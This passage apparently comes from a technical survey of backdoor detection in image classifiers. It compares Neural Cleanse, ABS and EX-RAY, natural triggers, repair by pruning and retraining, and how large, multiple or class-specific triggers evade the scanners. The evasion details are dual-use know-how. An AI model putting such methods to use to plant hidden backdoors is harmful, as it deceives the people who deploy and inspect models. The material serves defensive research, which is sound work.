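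Benign neurons are hard to activate alone because many neurons respond to the same pixels. A neuron that responds to wheels, for instance, probably shares its input with neurons for circles, dark rubber and road surfaces, so drawing a wheel activates them all. The other neurons also change the scores, and the peak that ABS predicted may never appear. Liu and colleagues call this confounding. A compromised neuron should be less affected because training makes the network respond to the trigger whatever else the image shows.

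In one example from a backdoored digit recogniser, a benign neuron and a compromised one had similar stimulation functions, so both became candidates. The benign neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8 on any input, stamped or not, and at that value it did not affect the label. The compromised neuron's activation reached 10.4 on a stamped image.

In all 12 combinations of data set and network that Liu and colleagues report, the ABS search raised the activation of compromised neurons more than that of the candidates it rejected. In one group of CIFAR-10 networks, the increase was 102 times the original value for compromised neurons and at most 7.6 times for the others. Label scores also rose much more for compromised neurons, but that comparison is partly circular. They classified a neuron as compromised if its recovered patch worked about as well as the best one, and a patch works by raising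 the label's score.

The formula contains no term for any label. The search looks for a patch that excites a neuron, and ABS then tests whether that patch changes the network's answers on images the search has not used. The share of these images that receives the suspected label is the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger, or REASR. ABS can treat this rate as evidence of a backdoor because the search did not optimise for it. Neural Cleanse forces every label's patch to the same success rate, so it has to compare patch sizes instead.

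### Results on 321 models

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. They trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves and took seven from earlier work, including three from Gu and colleagues and three from the 2018 attack. They used nine kinds of trigger in their own models: five patches, two patterns that altered the image without covering it, and two photo filters. Most of the patches and patterns affected about 6% of the image.

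The experiments were less varied than these totals suggest. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs), both with 32-by-32-pixel images, account for 162 of the 177 backdoored models, and all but one of those 162 use one of the same nine triggers.

ABS received one image per label, selected ten candidate neurons in each model and searched for a trigger from each neuron. It used 30% of the images for the search and the rest to measure REASR. The table's last column gives the range across triggers. NiN, VGG, ResNet and Fast R-CNN are standard network designs.

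| Data set | Network | Highest REASR, clean models | REASR, backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 80% | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 80% | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 60% | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 60% | 90–100% |
| GTSRB | NiN | 33% | 97–100% |
| GTSRB | VGG | 65% | 95–100% |
| GTSRB | ResNet110 | 53% | 93–100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | VGG | 20% | 90–100% |
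| VGG-Face (2,622 people) | VGG | 10% | 100% |
| Age estimation | Small convolutional network | 38% | 100% |
| USTS (American traffic signs) | Fast R-CNN | 5% | 77–98% |

In every row, the backdoored models score above the clean ones. Across rows the scores overlap slightly, since the lowest for a backdoored model is 77% and the highest for a clean one is 80%. The backdoored model at 77% still scored far above its clean counterpart, which scored 5%. The margin is smallest for CIFAR-10, although only two of the 20 clean VGG models reached 80% and most were below 65%. The clean models' high scores came from ordinary features that the networks had learned too strongly.

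The CIFAR-10 scores are also coarse. With one image for each of the ten labels, each image counts for at least ten percentage points of REASR, so a clean model at 80% and a backdoored one at 90% may differ by a single image. On the method's code page, Liu supplies a second set of 50 images and notes that using more images can make the results more stable.

ABS judges a model by comparing the candidates' REASR with the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons and looking for an outlier. Liu and colleagues published the raw scores instead of these verdicts because the verdicts depend on adjustable settings. Their results therefore show that the two groups differ, but don't give a false-alarm rate. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same research group, uses a fixed threshold of 88%. Applied to the table, that threshold would clear every clean model but miss the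 backdoored one that scored 77%.

### Side by side with Neural Cleanse

Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same models, once with one image per label and once with the full training set. They averaged five runs because Neural Cleanse's result depends on a random starting point. This table leaves out the photo filters, and its times are for one image per label.

| Data set and network | ABS "detection rate", one image per label | Neural Cleanse, one image per label | Neural Cleanse, all training images | ABS time (seconds) | Neural Cleanse time (seconds) |
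|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 98% | 22% | 67% | 115 | 330 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 98% | 27% | 60% | 300 | 820 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 340 | 740 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 1,270 | 1,370 |
| GTSRB, NiN | 100% | 22% | 78% | 234 | 15,800 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 99% | 22% | 60% | 560 | 30,200 |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 98% | 33% | 67% | 1,580 | 50,400 |
| GTSRB, LeNet | 100% | 0% | 100% | 220 | 1,256 |
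| ImageNet, VGG | 95% | Timed out | Timed out | 4,920 | Timed out |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 100% | Timed out | Timed out | 18,300 | Timed out |
| Age estimation | 100% | 0% | 0% | 400 | 417 |
| USTS, Fast R-CNN | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1,250 | Not applicable |

The percentages for the two methods measure different things. For Neural Cleanse, they are the share of backdoored models for which the flagged labels included the target. For ABS, Liu and colleagues averaged the REASR scores. The 98% in the first row comes from averaging six triggers at 100% and one at 90%, so it is not the share of models that ABS identified. By this measure, a clean CIFAR-10 model with a REASR of 80% would have a "detection rate" of 80%. The table does not use this average throughout. The three USTS models have an average REASR of about 91%, but their entry is 100%, which may be a share of models.

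The choice of triggers also put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage. Most covered about 6% of the image, and in the same paper Neural Cleanse did far better on smaller ones. Liu and colleagues tried changing its settings to improve its results when it had one image per label. For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, this raised detection from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean models it correctly passed fell from 100% to 72%.

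Cheng and colleagues compare the two methods more fairly, scoring both by the share of models classified correctly. On 20 clean models and 20 backdoored with a small patch that worked on every class, Neural Cleanse reached 88% and ABS 93%, a difference of about two models. Yingqi Liu co-wrote the paper, so this is not an outside test either.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021), an outside group, measured in *CatchBackdoor* how often the triggers recovered by each method produced the target label on seven kinds of network. For backdoors like those Gu and colleagues planted, the rates were 79% to 84% for Neural Cleanse and 86% to 92% for ABS. ABS had a larger advantage on the 2018 attack, which works through a chosen neuron. With an apple-shaped trigger, the rates for that attack were 51% to 63% for Neural Cleanse and 73% to 81% for ABS.

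Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for every label, while ABS examines every neuron and then searches from only ten of them. ABS was therefore 32 to 68 times faster on three of the GTSRB networks, which have 43 labels, but barely faster on the ResNet110 with ten labels. For VGG-Face, the stimulation analysis took five hours and the trigger searches five minutes, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours. Liu and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse as scanning the labels one by one, so they probably did not use its shortened version, which completes the search for only 200 labels. That version would have saved time on ImageNet and VGG-Face, but not on GTSRB.

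### Is one neuron enough?

In the models that Liu and colleagues trained without trying to evade ABS, any one compromised neuron was enough to recover a working trigger. They counted a candidate neuron as compromised if its REASR was within five percentage points of the best in that model, and found between two and eight such neurons per model on average. For 15 backdoored NiN models, they also searched for triggers that excited all the compromised neurons together. These triggers looked no closer to the originals than those recovered from single neurons, and both kinds had a very high REASR.

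Liu and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 models with extra objectives meant to prevent any single neuron from standing out. They strengthened each objective until accuracy on clean images had fallen by about three percentage points or the objective's value was close to zero. The backdoors still worked every time. ABS detected all of these models, but it had to search from the top 40 candidates instead of the top ten because the neuron that could reveal the backdoor ranked lower. Searching from more candidates also gives a clean model more chances to produce a high REASR by accident, and Liu and colleagues do not report how clean models score with 40.

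Other experiments found a backdoor for which one neuron was not enough. Jin and colleagues trace backdoors to paths of influential neurons through successive layers. For one attack designed to evade detection, triggers they built from a single neuron did not reach a high success rate, while triggers built from the three most influential neurons succeeded more than 65% of the time. Neither ABS nor Neural Cleanse detected this attack in any of the seven kinds of network. The single-neuron result could partly reflect their search procedure, but the failure of ABS is also consistent with a backdoor that depends on more than one neuron.

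Later work often treats the backdoor as a property of many neurons. *UNIT* (2024) picks out the most important 1% of neurons in one layer and finds that their activations are much higher on stamped images than on clean ones. This is consistent with the one-neuron premise, since one of these neurons might still be enough to trigger the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes attacks that spread the backdoor's signal over several layers or into properties of the whole image, which is a more serious problem for the premise. The survey concludes that defenders then need to combine evidence from several layers.

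ABS could in principle excite groups of neurons, and Liu and colleagues note that the program would need little change. But a layer with 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so the defender would need a good way to guess which neurons belong together.

The version of ABS that the group entered in a later detection competition eases the problem differently. According to Liu, its trigger search also includes a term that raises the target label's score. If the suspected neuron is not enough by itself, the search can find a trigger that also activates other neurons involved in producing the label, without anyone having to list them. Cheng and colleagues describe ABS as Neural Cleanse with an added term for a few compromised neurons. That description fits the competition version better than the 2019 algorithm, which had no term for the label.

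However, combining the two approaches weakens the original test. In 2019, a high REASR was informative because the search optimised only for exciting a neuron. When the search also optimises for the label, a high success rate partly results from that objective, even on new images, so the defender has more reason to check how high clean models score under the same procedure.

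## What the search has found: the planted trigger, a substitute or an ordinary feature

When a recovered pattern forces a label on new images, its success rate does not show where the pattern came from. It may be the attacker's own pattern, exactly or to within a few pixels. It may be a substitute, a different pattern that activates the same backdoor. Or it may be a natural trigger, a pattern nobody planted that works because the network relies too heavily on some ordinary feature of the class. The table lists four tests and the result expected in each case.

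| Test | Planted pattern | Substitute | Natural trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it look like the planted trigger? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it activate the same neurons as the planted trigger? | Yes | At least some | Few or none |
| Does it work on images that the search did not use? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it resemble something in clean images of the target class? | No | No | Usually |

Only someone who already has the planted trigger can compare pixels or activations with it, so those two tests are useful in experiments but not in ordinary defence. A defender can run only the other two, which are the test on new images and the comparison with clean images of the target class. The test on new images rules out patterns that merely fit the few images used in the search, but planted triggers, substitutes and natural triggers all pass it. The defender therefore depends on the comparison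 with clean images, which is the hardest test to make precise.

### How closely recovered triggers match planted ones

Wang and colleagues knew the planted trigger in all six of their backdoored networks, so they could compare it with what Neural Cleanse recovered. Every recovered trigger succeeded on more than 97.5% of images, as the search was meant to ensure. The masks and activations varied much more between networks.

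| Model | Mask norm, planted | Mask norm, recovered | Activation, clean images | Activation, recovered trigger | Activation, planted trigger | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 0.775 |
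| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 0.117 |

In the first four networks, which learned their backdoors from poisoned training data, each recovered patch was in the same place as the planted white square. For GTSRB and YouTube Face, the patch's norm was more than 90% of the planted square's. In the networks that take colour images, the recovered patches contained many non-white pixels.

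Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences between the planted and recovered triggers. Training may teach the network a slightly different shape or colour from the one the attacker stamped, in which case the planted trigger is not the most effective one. The search's size penalty also removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need. In PubFig, it left a patch with less than a third of the planted trigger's norm.

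In the two networks from the 2018 attack, the recovered trigger looked different from the planted one and lay in another part of the image. Its mask norm was about 11 times smaller than the planted trigger's in Trojan Square and about 6 times smaller in Trojan Watermark. Wang and colleagues think an attack through chosen neurons also disturbs others, so more patterns can set off the backdoor and the search finds the smallest.

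A recovered trigger may still be the planted one even if it appears in a different position. Some triggers that ABS recovered also lay elsewhere in the image, but Liu and colleagues found that those backdoors worked at any position. The starting point of the search determined where the patch ended up, so a fair comparison of pixels has to allow for such shifts.

Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last layer before the output by how much more active they were on stamped images than on clean ones. The backdoor still worked when the researchers set all but the top 1% to zero. In the MNIST and GTSRB networks this layer has 512 neurons, so the top 1% is about five. The activation columns give the average activation of the top 1% on 1,000 randomly chosen images.

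The recovered trigger raised the activation of these neurons above normal less than the planted trigger did. The increase was 84% to 87% as large in MNIST, GTSRB and YouTube Face, 68% as large in PubFig, 45% in Trojan Watermark and 40% in Trojan Square.

The last column compares the top 1% of neurons for the recovered trigger with the top 1% for the planted one. It divides the number of neurons the groups share by the number in either group, so identical groups score 1. Trojan Square scored 0.104, which means each group shared only about a fifth of its neurons with the other. The recovered trigger still nearly quadrupled the activation of the planted trigger's neurons, so it seems to use the same backdoor, though largely through other neurons.

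### What a recovered trigger can repair

A defender who has to keep a backdoored network can use the recovered trigger to repair it. Wang and colleagues tried three repair methods and measured how well each one stopped the planted trigger, a test a real defender could not run.

The simplest defense is a filter that rejects any image that strongly activates the neurons most responsive to the recovered trigger. The defender uses clean images to set the activation threshold. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.63% of stamped images in the four poisoned networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two networks from the 2018 attack.

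Pruning permanently sets the output of selected neurons to zero. It starts with those that respond most to the recovered trigger and stops once that trigger no longer works. In the GTSRB model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the last layer before the output cut the planted trigger's success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about 5%. Although 1% of the neurons can be enough to activate the backdoor, 30% had to be pruned because lower-ranked neurons can still activate it after the top ones are removed.

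The choice of layer matters too. In YouTube Face, the same layer has only 160 neurons, and pruning it reduced accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought the success rate below 1% in all four poisoned networks. It removed at most 8% of the neurons and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8%.

Pruning failed on the Trojan Square model because the recovered trigger was a substitute for the planted one. Pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still succeeded on 87.3% of images. A defender, who can test only the recovered trigger, would conclude that the repair had almost worked, even though the attacker could still use the backdoor nearly as before.

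The third method, unlearning, retrains the network to give correct answers when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images (all of them for PubFig), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of this sample and kept the correct labels. They then trained the network for one pass over the sample. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the planted trigger and with clean images alone. The table gives the planted trigger's success rate in each case.

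| Model | Before repair | Retrained with recovered trigger | Retrained with planted trigger | Retrained on clean images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

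Retraining with the recovered trigger worked in every network, including Trojan Square, where pruning with the same trigger had failed. But retraining on clean images alone cut Trojan Square's attack success rate to 10.91%, so adding the substitute trigger lowered it by only about seven more percentage points. In Trojan Watermark, adding the substitute didn't help at all. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 2018 attack depends on a few precisely adjusted neurons, which ordinary retraining easily resets.

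Retraining the poisoned networks on clean images barely weakened the backdoor, and nearly all of the reduction came from adding the recovered trigger. But in those networks, the recovered trigger activated much the same neurons as the planted one. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a poor substitute for the planted trigger could remove a backdoor that survives ordinary retraining.

Any loss of accuracy was small. The largest was 3.6 percentage points, in GTSRB, where retraining on clean images alone lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. In Trojan Square, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.2%, slightly above the network's 77.2% before the attack.

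A single search may also miss some triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in a GTSRB network, each in a different position but all with the same target label. One round of search and unlearning disabled only one of them. After three rounds, all nine had attack success rates below 5%.

A network may still contain a backdoor even after repeated repair. In their final report on the American research programme TrojAI, Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem. The methods the programme explored can reduce the threat, but some of the weakness may remain.

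### Wings, antlers and other natural triggers

The search can return an ordinary feature even when the network has been backdoored. Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target label. The result of running Neural Cleanse for that label depended on the random starting point, with a 60% chance of a pattern close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of one that resembled a wing.

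Both patterns force the label, so both are valid solutions to the search problem. But the wing-like pattern may not be noticeably smaller than the patterns for other labels, in which case the defender misses the backdoor. Repeating the search reduces this risk. If the runs are independent, the chance that three runs all produce the wing is about 6%. But repetition also gives each clean label more chances to yield an unusually small patch, so the defender should run the same repeated search on clean reference networks.

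Clean networks also have natural triggers, which explain the high REASR of some clean CIFAR-10 networks under ABS. Liu and colleagues' examples resembled antlers, which most deer in CIFAR-10 have, and made the network classify images as deer.

A much smaller pattern can have a stronger effect. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined a network from the official collection of the PyTorch library, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, caused the network to assign the same label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. The square that Wang and colleagues planted in PubFig images of the same resolution measured 24 by 24 pixels.

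A clean label that needs only a small patch undermines the premise that clean labels need large ones. Neural Cleanse is likely to flag a network if only one label has such a small patch, but may not flag it if many do.

In an experiment, the researchers know which networks have backdoors, but in practice perhaps nobody knows. Liu and colleagues ran ABS on 30 Caffe Model Zoo networks without knowing anything about their history. Half sorted faces into eight age groups and half into two genders. They again gave ABS one image per label, and they tested each recovered trigger on 1,000 random images.

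Two networks had a REASR above 85%. In one, the patch made the network place 88.1% of the images in the age group 25 to 32. In the other, it produced the answer "female" for 85.9%. The difference lies in how the other networks for the same task scored:

- **Age:** 11, 12, 19, 23, 25, 25, 26, 26, 29, 33, 43, 46, 55, 57 and 88%
- **Gender:** 55, 59, 62, 65, 66, 69, 70, 71, 72, 72, 72, 77, 80, 83 and 86%

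The gender network has the highest score in its group, but all the gender networks score highly. With two labels, a random test image has a roughly even chance of being labelled "female", which may explain why no gender network scored below 55%. The age network scored 31 percentage points above the next highest age network. For these scores, the anomaly index formula gives about 6.0 for the age network and 1.7 for the gender network. This calculation is rough, since it would also put the age networks that scored 55% and 57% over the usual threshold of 2.

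The age network's accuracy was 71.2%, close to the others' average of 75.3%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed a problem. Liu and colleagues call the network "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". The high success rate could come from a planted backdoor or from something the network learned about faces of that age, and we can't tell which from success rates alone.

### Separating planted from natural triggers

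Liu and colleagues suggested checking whether a recovered trigger appears in clean images of the target class. Comparing pixels does not work well, because an object such as an antler can appear anywhere in a picture. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) instead compare features in an inner layer of the network.

They reason that a natural trigger which turns class V into class T should consist of the features that normally distinguish V from T. One clean network in their tests had two classes of synthetic traffic sign, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS found a patch resembling that symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse wrongly reported a backdoor. In a backdoored network from the same collection, the planted trigger was a purple polygon, which had little to do with the difference between the two classes.

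EX-RAY works on triggers that another method has already found:

1. A scanner such as ABS supplies a trigger that makes the network classify images of V as T.
2. EX-RAY finds the smallest set of inner features that distinguishes clean images of V from clean images of T. It records them in a mask M₁, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each feature.
3. It does the same for clean images of V and those same images with the trigger, which gives a second mask, M₂.
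4. If the two masks largely overlap, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. If all of a network's recovered triggers are natural, it classifies the network as clean.

To find a mask, EX-RAY splits the network in two. The function g turns an image into the features of the chosen layer, and h turns those features into a label. For an image v of class V and an image t of class T, the mask M must satisfy

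h((1 − M) · g(v) + M · g(t)) = T and

h((1 − M) · g(t) + M · g(v)) = V.

The first condition is that copying the selected features from t into v makes the classifier output T, and the second is that copying them from v into t makes it output V. The search starts with every entry of M at 1, which exchanges all the features and so must satisfy both conditions, and then makes the sum of the entries as small as it can. When there are several images per class, the search pairs them at random, which takes much less computation than checking every combination.

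The second condition accounts for patches that work by suppressing the features of V instead of adding those of T. For such patches, copying features from T into V may never reveal which features of V mattered. In one clean network, masks that met only the first condition shared only one entry, although the trigger was natural. Masks that met both conditions had much in common.

EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if

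sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂)),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1, and min(M₁, M₂) takes the smaller entry at each position. Suppose a layer has five features and M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0.5, 1). A natural trigger might give M₂ = (0, 0.2, 1, 0.4, 0.8). The smaller entries add up to 2.2, which is 92% of the smaller mask's total of 2.4. A planted trigger might give (1, 0.8, 0, 0.5, 0), for which the overlap is 0.5, or 22% of 2.3. Any β between those percentages separates the two.

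Random pairing and a shortage of images can make the masks differ even when the trigger is natural. EX-RAY therefore also tests whether each mask works in place of the other. It uses M₁ to exchange features between clean and stamped images of V, and M₂ to exchange them between clean images of V and T. If more than 80% of the predictions change as intended in every case, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural.

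Liu, Shen and colleagues tested the method on models from TrojAI's second competition round, including 276 with polygon triggers and 552 clean ones. They gave ABS a generous limit on trigger size so that it would miss few backdoors, though this caused many false alarms. ABS alone flagged 254 of the backdoored models and 218 of the clean ones. After EX-RAY removed the triggers it classified as natural, 198 backdoored and 19 clean models remained flagged. The share of flagged models that had a backdoor rose from 54% to 91%, but the share of backdoored models missed also rose, from 8% to 28%.

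Requiring both conditions improved the results. With only the first, the method kept 157 backdoored models and 19 clean ones. With only the second, it kept 134 backdoored models and 4 clean ones. When Neural Cleanse supplied the triggers, EX-RAY reduced the number of clean models flagged from 332 to 73, but it also reduced the number of the 252 backdoored models flagged from 180 to 127.

EX-RAY's errors follow from its method of comparing a recovered pattern with the features that distinguish the two classes. In one backdoored network, the classes differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as a natural feature. In one clean network, the classes were so alike that an arbitrary disturbance could turn one into the other. The recovered pattern resembled neither class's distinguishing features, so EX-RAY classified it as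 a planted trigger.

An attacker could exploit this by training the network so that stamped images produce the same inner activations as clean images of the target class. Liu, Shen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with an 8 by 8 patch. At the strongest setting that left the network usable, ABS and EX-RAY together still flagged the backdoored network, but they also flagged 13 of 20 clean ones. The attack also reduced the network's accuracy, which was 82% at this setting and 89% at the weakest.

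### Is a natural trigger a false alarm?

EX-RAY treats warnings about natural triggers as mistakes and is designed to suppress them. Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones and that defenders should look for them. The two papers come from the same research group, and all six EX-RAY authors worked on both.

Liu, Shen and colleagues argue that natural triggers are inevitable. In a clean ImageNet network, they found a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird, that made the network classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. Any network that tells two similar birds apart may have such a weakness, and they see no reason to blame its maker. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which need a low rate of false warnings. Users should reject a malicious network but can use a merely imperfect one with care.

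The researchers also report that natural triggers are harder to remove. They applied unlearning to five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and measured how large a patch the search needed before and after. For planted triggers, the average size rose from 19 to 97 and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. For natural triggers, it rose from 25.8 to 60.2 and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The sample is small, but the results fit the idea that natural triggers are features the network uses for ordinary classification.

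Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker with a copy of a clean network and a few images can search for a natural trigger just as a defender would, without touching the training data. They compare natural triggers to flaws in ordinary software, which attackers can exploit whether a programmer put them there on purpose or by accident. Their detectors found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, 40 of them for images, and every model had at least one. Existing scanners found at most 65. Tao and colleagues attribute the backdoors mainly to the composition of the data sets, and report that further training could remove the weaknesses they studied while reducing accuracy by less than 2%.

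This last result weakens the claim that natural triggers are inevitable. Liu, Shen and colleagues also support that claim with an extreme case, in which a picture of class T covers 80% of another image and the network classifies the result as T. Tao and colleagues exclude such cases because they require that a person would still see the original class. The junco patch is small enough to meet that requirement. But Tao and colleagues' count of 315 includes triggers that work on only one class of image and triggers that change from image to image, so it is not a count of small universal patches.

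Other researchers also see some value in these warnings. Wang and colleagues consider it a useful warning when Neural Cleanse flags a clean label, and patching the labels it flagged reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Liu and colleagues say it is "partially true" that a strong natural feature is a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop such weaknesses by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. They say that these "natural Trojans" blur the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one, and that some backdoor detection methods can help find and fix such flaws.

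The disagreement is partly about whether a scanner should detect tampering or vulnerability. If a buyer wants to know whether someone has tampered with a network, flagging a natural trigger is an error. If every normally trained network has at least one natural trigger, finding one doesn't help the buyer decide which supplier to distrust. If the buyer wants to know whether someone could fool the network with a small sticker, flagging the same trigger is correct, and the useful details are the patch's size, its success rate and the classes it affects. No one knows whether the suspicious age network from the Caffe Model Zoo was tampered with, but a patch that puts 88% of faces in one age group is a good reason not to rely on the network.

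## Triggers that are large, partial or not patches

Neural Cleanse and ABS both work best when the attacker plants one small patch that affects images of every class. An attacker may instead use a larger trigger, several triggers, a trigger limited to certain classes or something other than a patch. Neural Cleanse can tolerate some changes to a patch's colour and shape. When Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, it still detected the backdoor in all four networks they had poisoned. It also worked on triangles and checkerboards in the GTSRB traffic-sign network. Triggers that are larger, more numerous or limited to certain classes cause more trouble.

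### Large patches

Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square trigger in GTSRB from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image, and the recovered patch grew with it. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target label's mask norm was no longer unusual and its anomaly index fell below the threshold. Neural Cleanse could detect triggers covering up to 18% of the image on MNIST and up to 39% on YouTube Face.

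The limit depends on how large a patch the clean labels need, since the target label stands out only if its own patch is much smaller. To force a clean label, a patch has to raise that label's score above every other score, on images of every other class. There are nine other scores in a network with ten labels, and 1,282 in YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues therefore expect clean labels to need larger patches in networks with more labels, so that a large trigger can still stand out. Their three results fit this explanation only loosely, because GTSRB has more than four times as many labels as MNIST but almost the same limit. The networks also differ in their images and design.

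Liu and colleagues report a much lower limit for Neural Cleanse: on CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, it detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. But the paper also gives a detection rate of about 67% for 6% triggers on CIFAR-10 when Neural Cleanse has all the training images, and its main comparison gives 60% for the VGG networks. The paper does not explain the difference, which could come from the choice of triggers.

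Liu and colleagues also state that Wang and colleagues had found Neural Cleanse less effective on triggers covering more than 6% of the image. This does not match the original paper, where the limits ranged from 18% to 39% and the method detected both 7% triggers from the 2018 attack. The two groups' results for GTSRB are also hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues detected white squares covering up to 19% of the image, while Liu and colleagues, on networks they had trained themselves, detected only 60% to 78% of triggers that mostly covered about 6%. Liu and colleagues' triggers included scattered pieces and faint overlays, and their networks had different designs, so neither figure is a general limit.

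An attacker may have little reason to keep the trigger small. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody sees it until the attack begins, when stealth may no longer matter much. Their argument is more convincing for image files sent to a server than for a sticker on a road sign, which passers-by can see.

ABS does not compare patch sizes between labels, and Liu and colleagues describe it as independent of trigger size. But its search limits the size of the mask, and their test on CIFAR-10 shows that this limit matters. The table gives the REASR for some of the combinations they tried.

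| Limit on mask size | Trigger covers 6% | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of image | 83% | 43% | 23% | 25% | 35% |
| 6% (the usual setting) | 100% | 100% | 33% | 58% | 40% |
| 14% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 75% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the usual setting, ABS recovers a working trigger for patches of up to 10% of the image. For larger patches, its REASR is below the 80% that some clean CIFAR-10 networks reached. Raising the mask-size limit to 25% fixes this for every trigger tested, but Liu and colleagues do not report how clean networks score at that setting. A larger mask also leaves more room for natural triggers, and the generous limit in the EX-RAY experiments caused many false alarms.

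### Several backdoors in one network

Neural Cleanse needs most labels to be clean, because it compares the smallest patch with the median. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting a separate trigger for each of several labels in one network, using colour patterns that did not overlap. On GTSRB, the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a backdoor. The test could handle up to 3 of 10 labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face.

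Each additional backdoor also increases the measured spread, so all these limits are well below half the labels, the point at which the median itself would break down. In the earlier ten-label example, the single label with a norm of 12 had an anomaly index of 5.5. If the next-smallest norms also fall to 12, the index is 4.6 with three such labels, 3.0 with four and 0.7 with five. The test fails with fewer backdoored labels when their patches are closer in size to the others.

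The search itself still worked. Every backdoored label in GTSRB had a smaller norm than every clean one, and the recovered patches looked like the planted ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the patches by eye. A defender could also repair every label without first deciding which are suspicious. When all 43 GTSRB labels had a backdoor, retraining with all the recovered patches reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

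This way of evading detection has little downside for the attacker on small networks. Networks trained on MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig could learn a trigger for every label without losing accuracy. On YouTube Face, however, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than about 200 labels had triggers, well before the outlier test failed at 375.

Having several triggers for the same label hinders repair more than detection. The search needs to find only one trigger to flag the label, but the others still work after the defender removes that one. This is why the GTSRB network with nine white squares needed three rounds of detection and retraining. The squares differed only in position, which may be why three rounds were enough. Triggers with less in common might need more rounds, and the defender does not know how many triggers there are.

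### Triggers that work on only some classes

A source-specific trigger might make a network classify stop signs as speed limit signs without affecting other signs. The argument behind Neural Cleanse starts by assuming that the planted patch sends images of every class to the target label, which this trigger does not do. A patch that works on every class may have to be as large as it would be in a clean network.

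To fix this, Wang and colleagues propose searching each pair of source and target labels separately, using only images of the source class. The outlier test then looks for a pair with an unusually small patch. This version of the method detected a backdoor they had planted for one pair of digits in an MNIST network. But a network with N labels has N(N − 1) such pairs, so the computation time rises by a factor of about N. If each search still took 14.6 seconds, the YouTube Face model would need about 278 days instead of 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues say that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the factor from N to log N, but they left evaluating it to later work.

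Searching pairs of classes also makes natural triggers a bigger problem, because even a clean network is likely to have some pairs of similar classes, such as juncos and hummingbirds, where a small patch is enough to change the prediction from one to the other.

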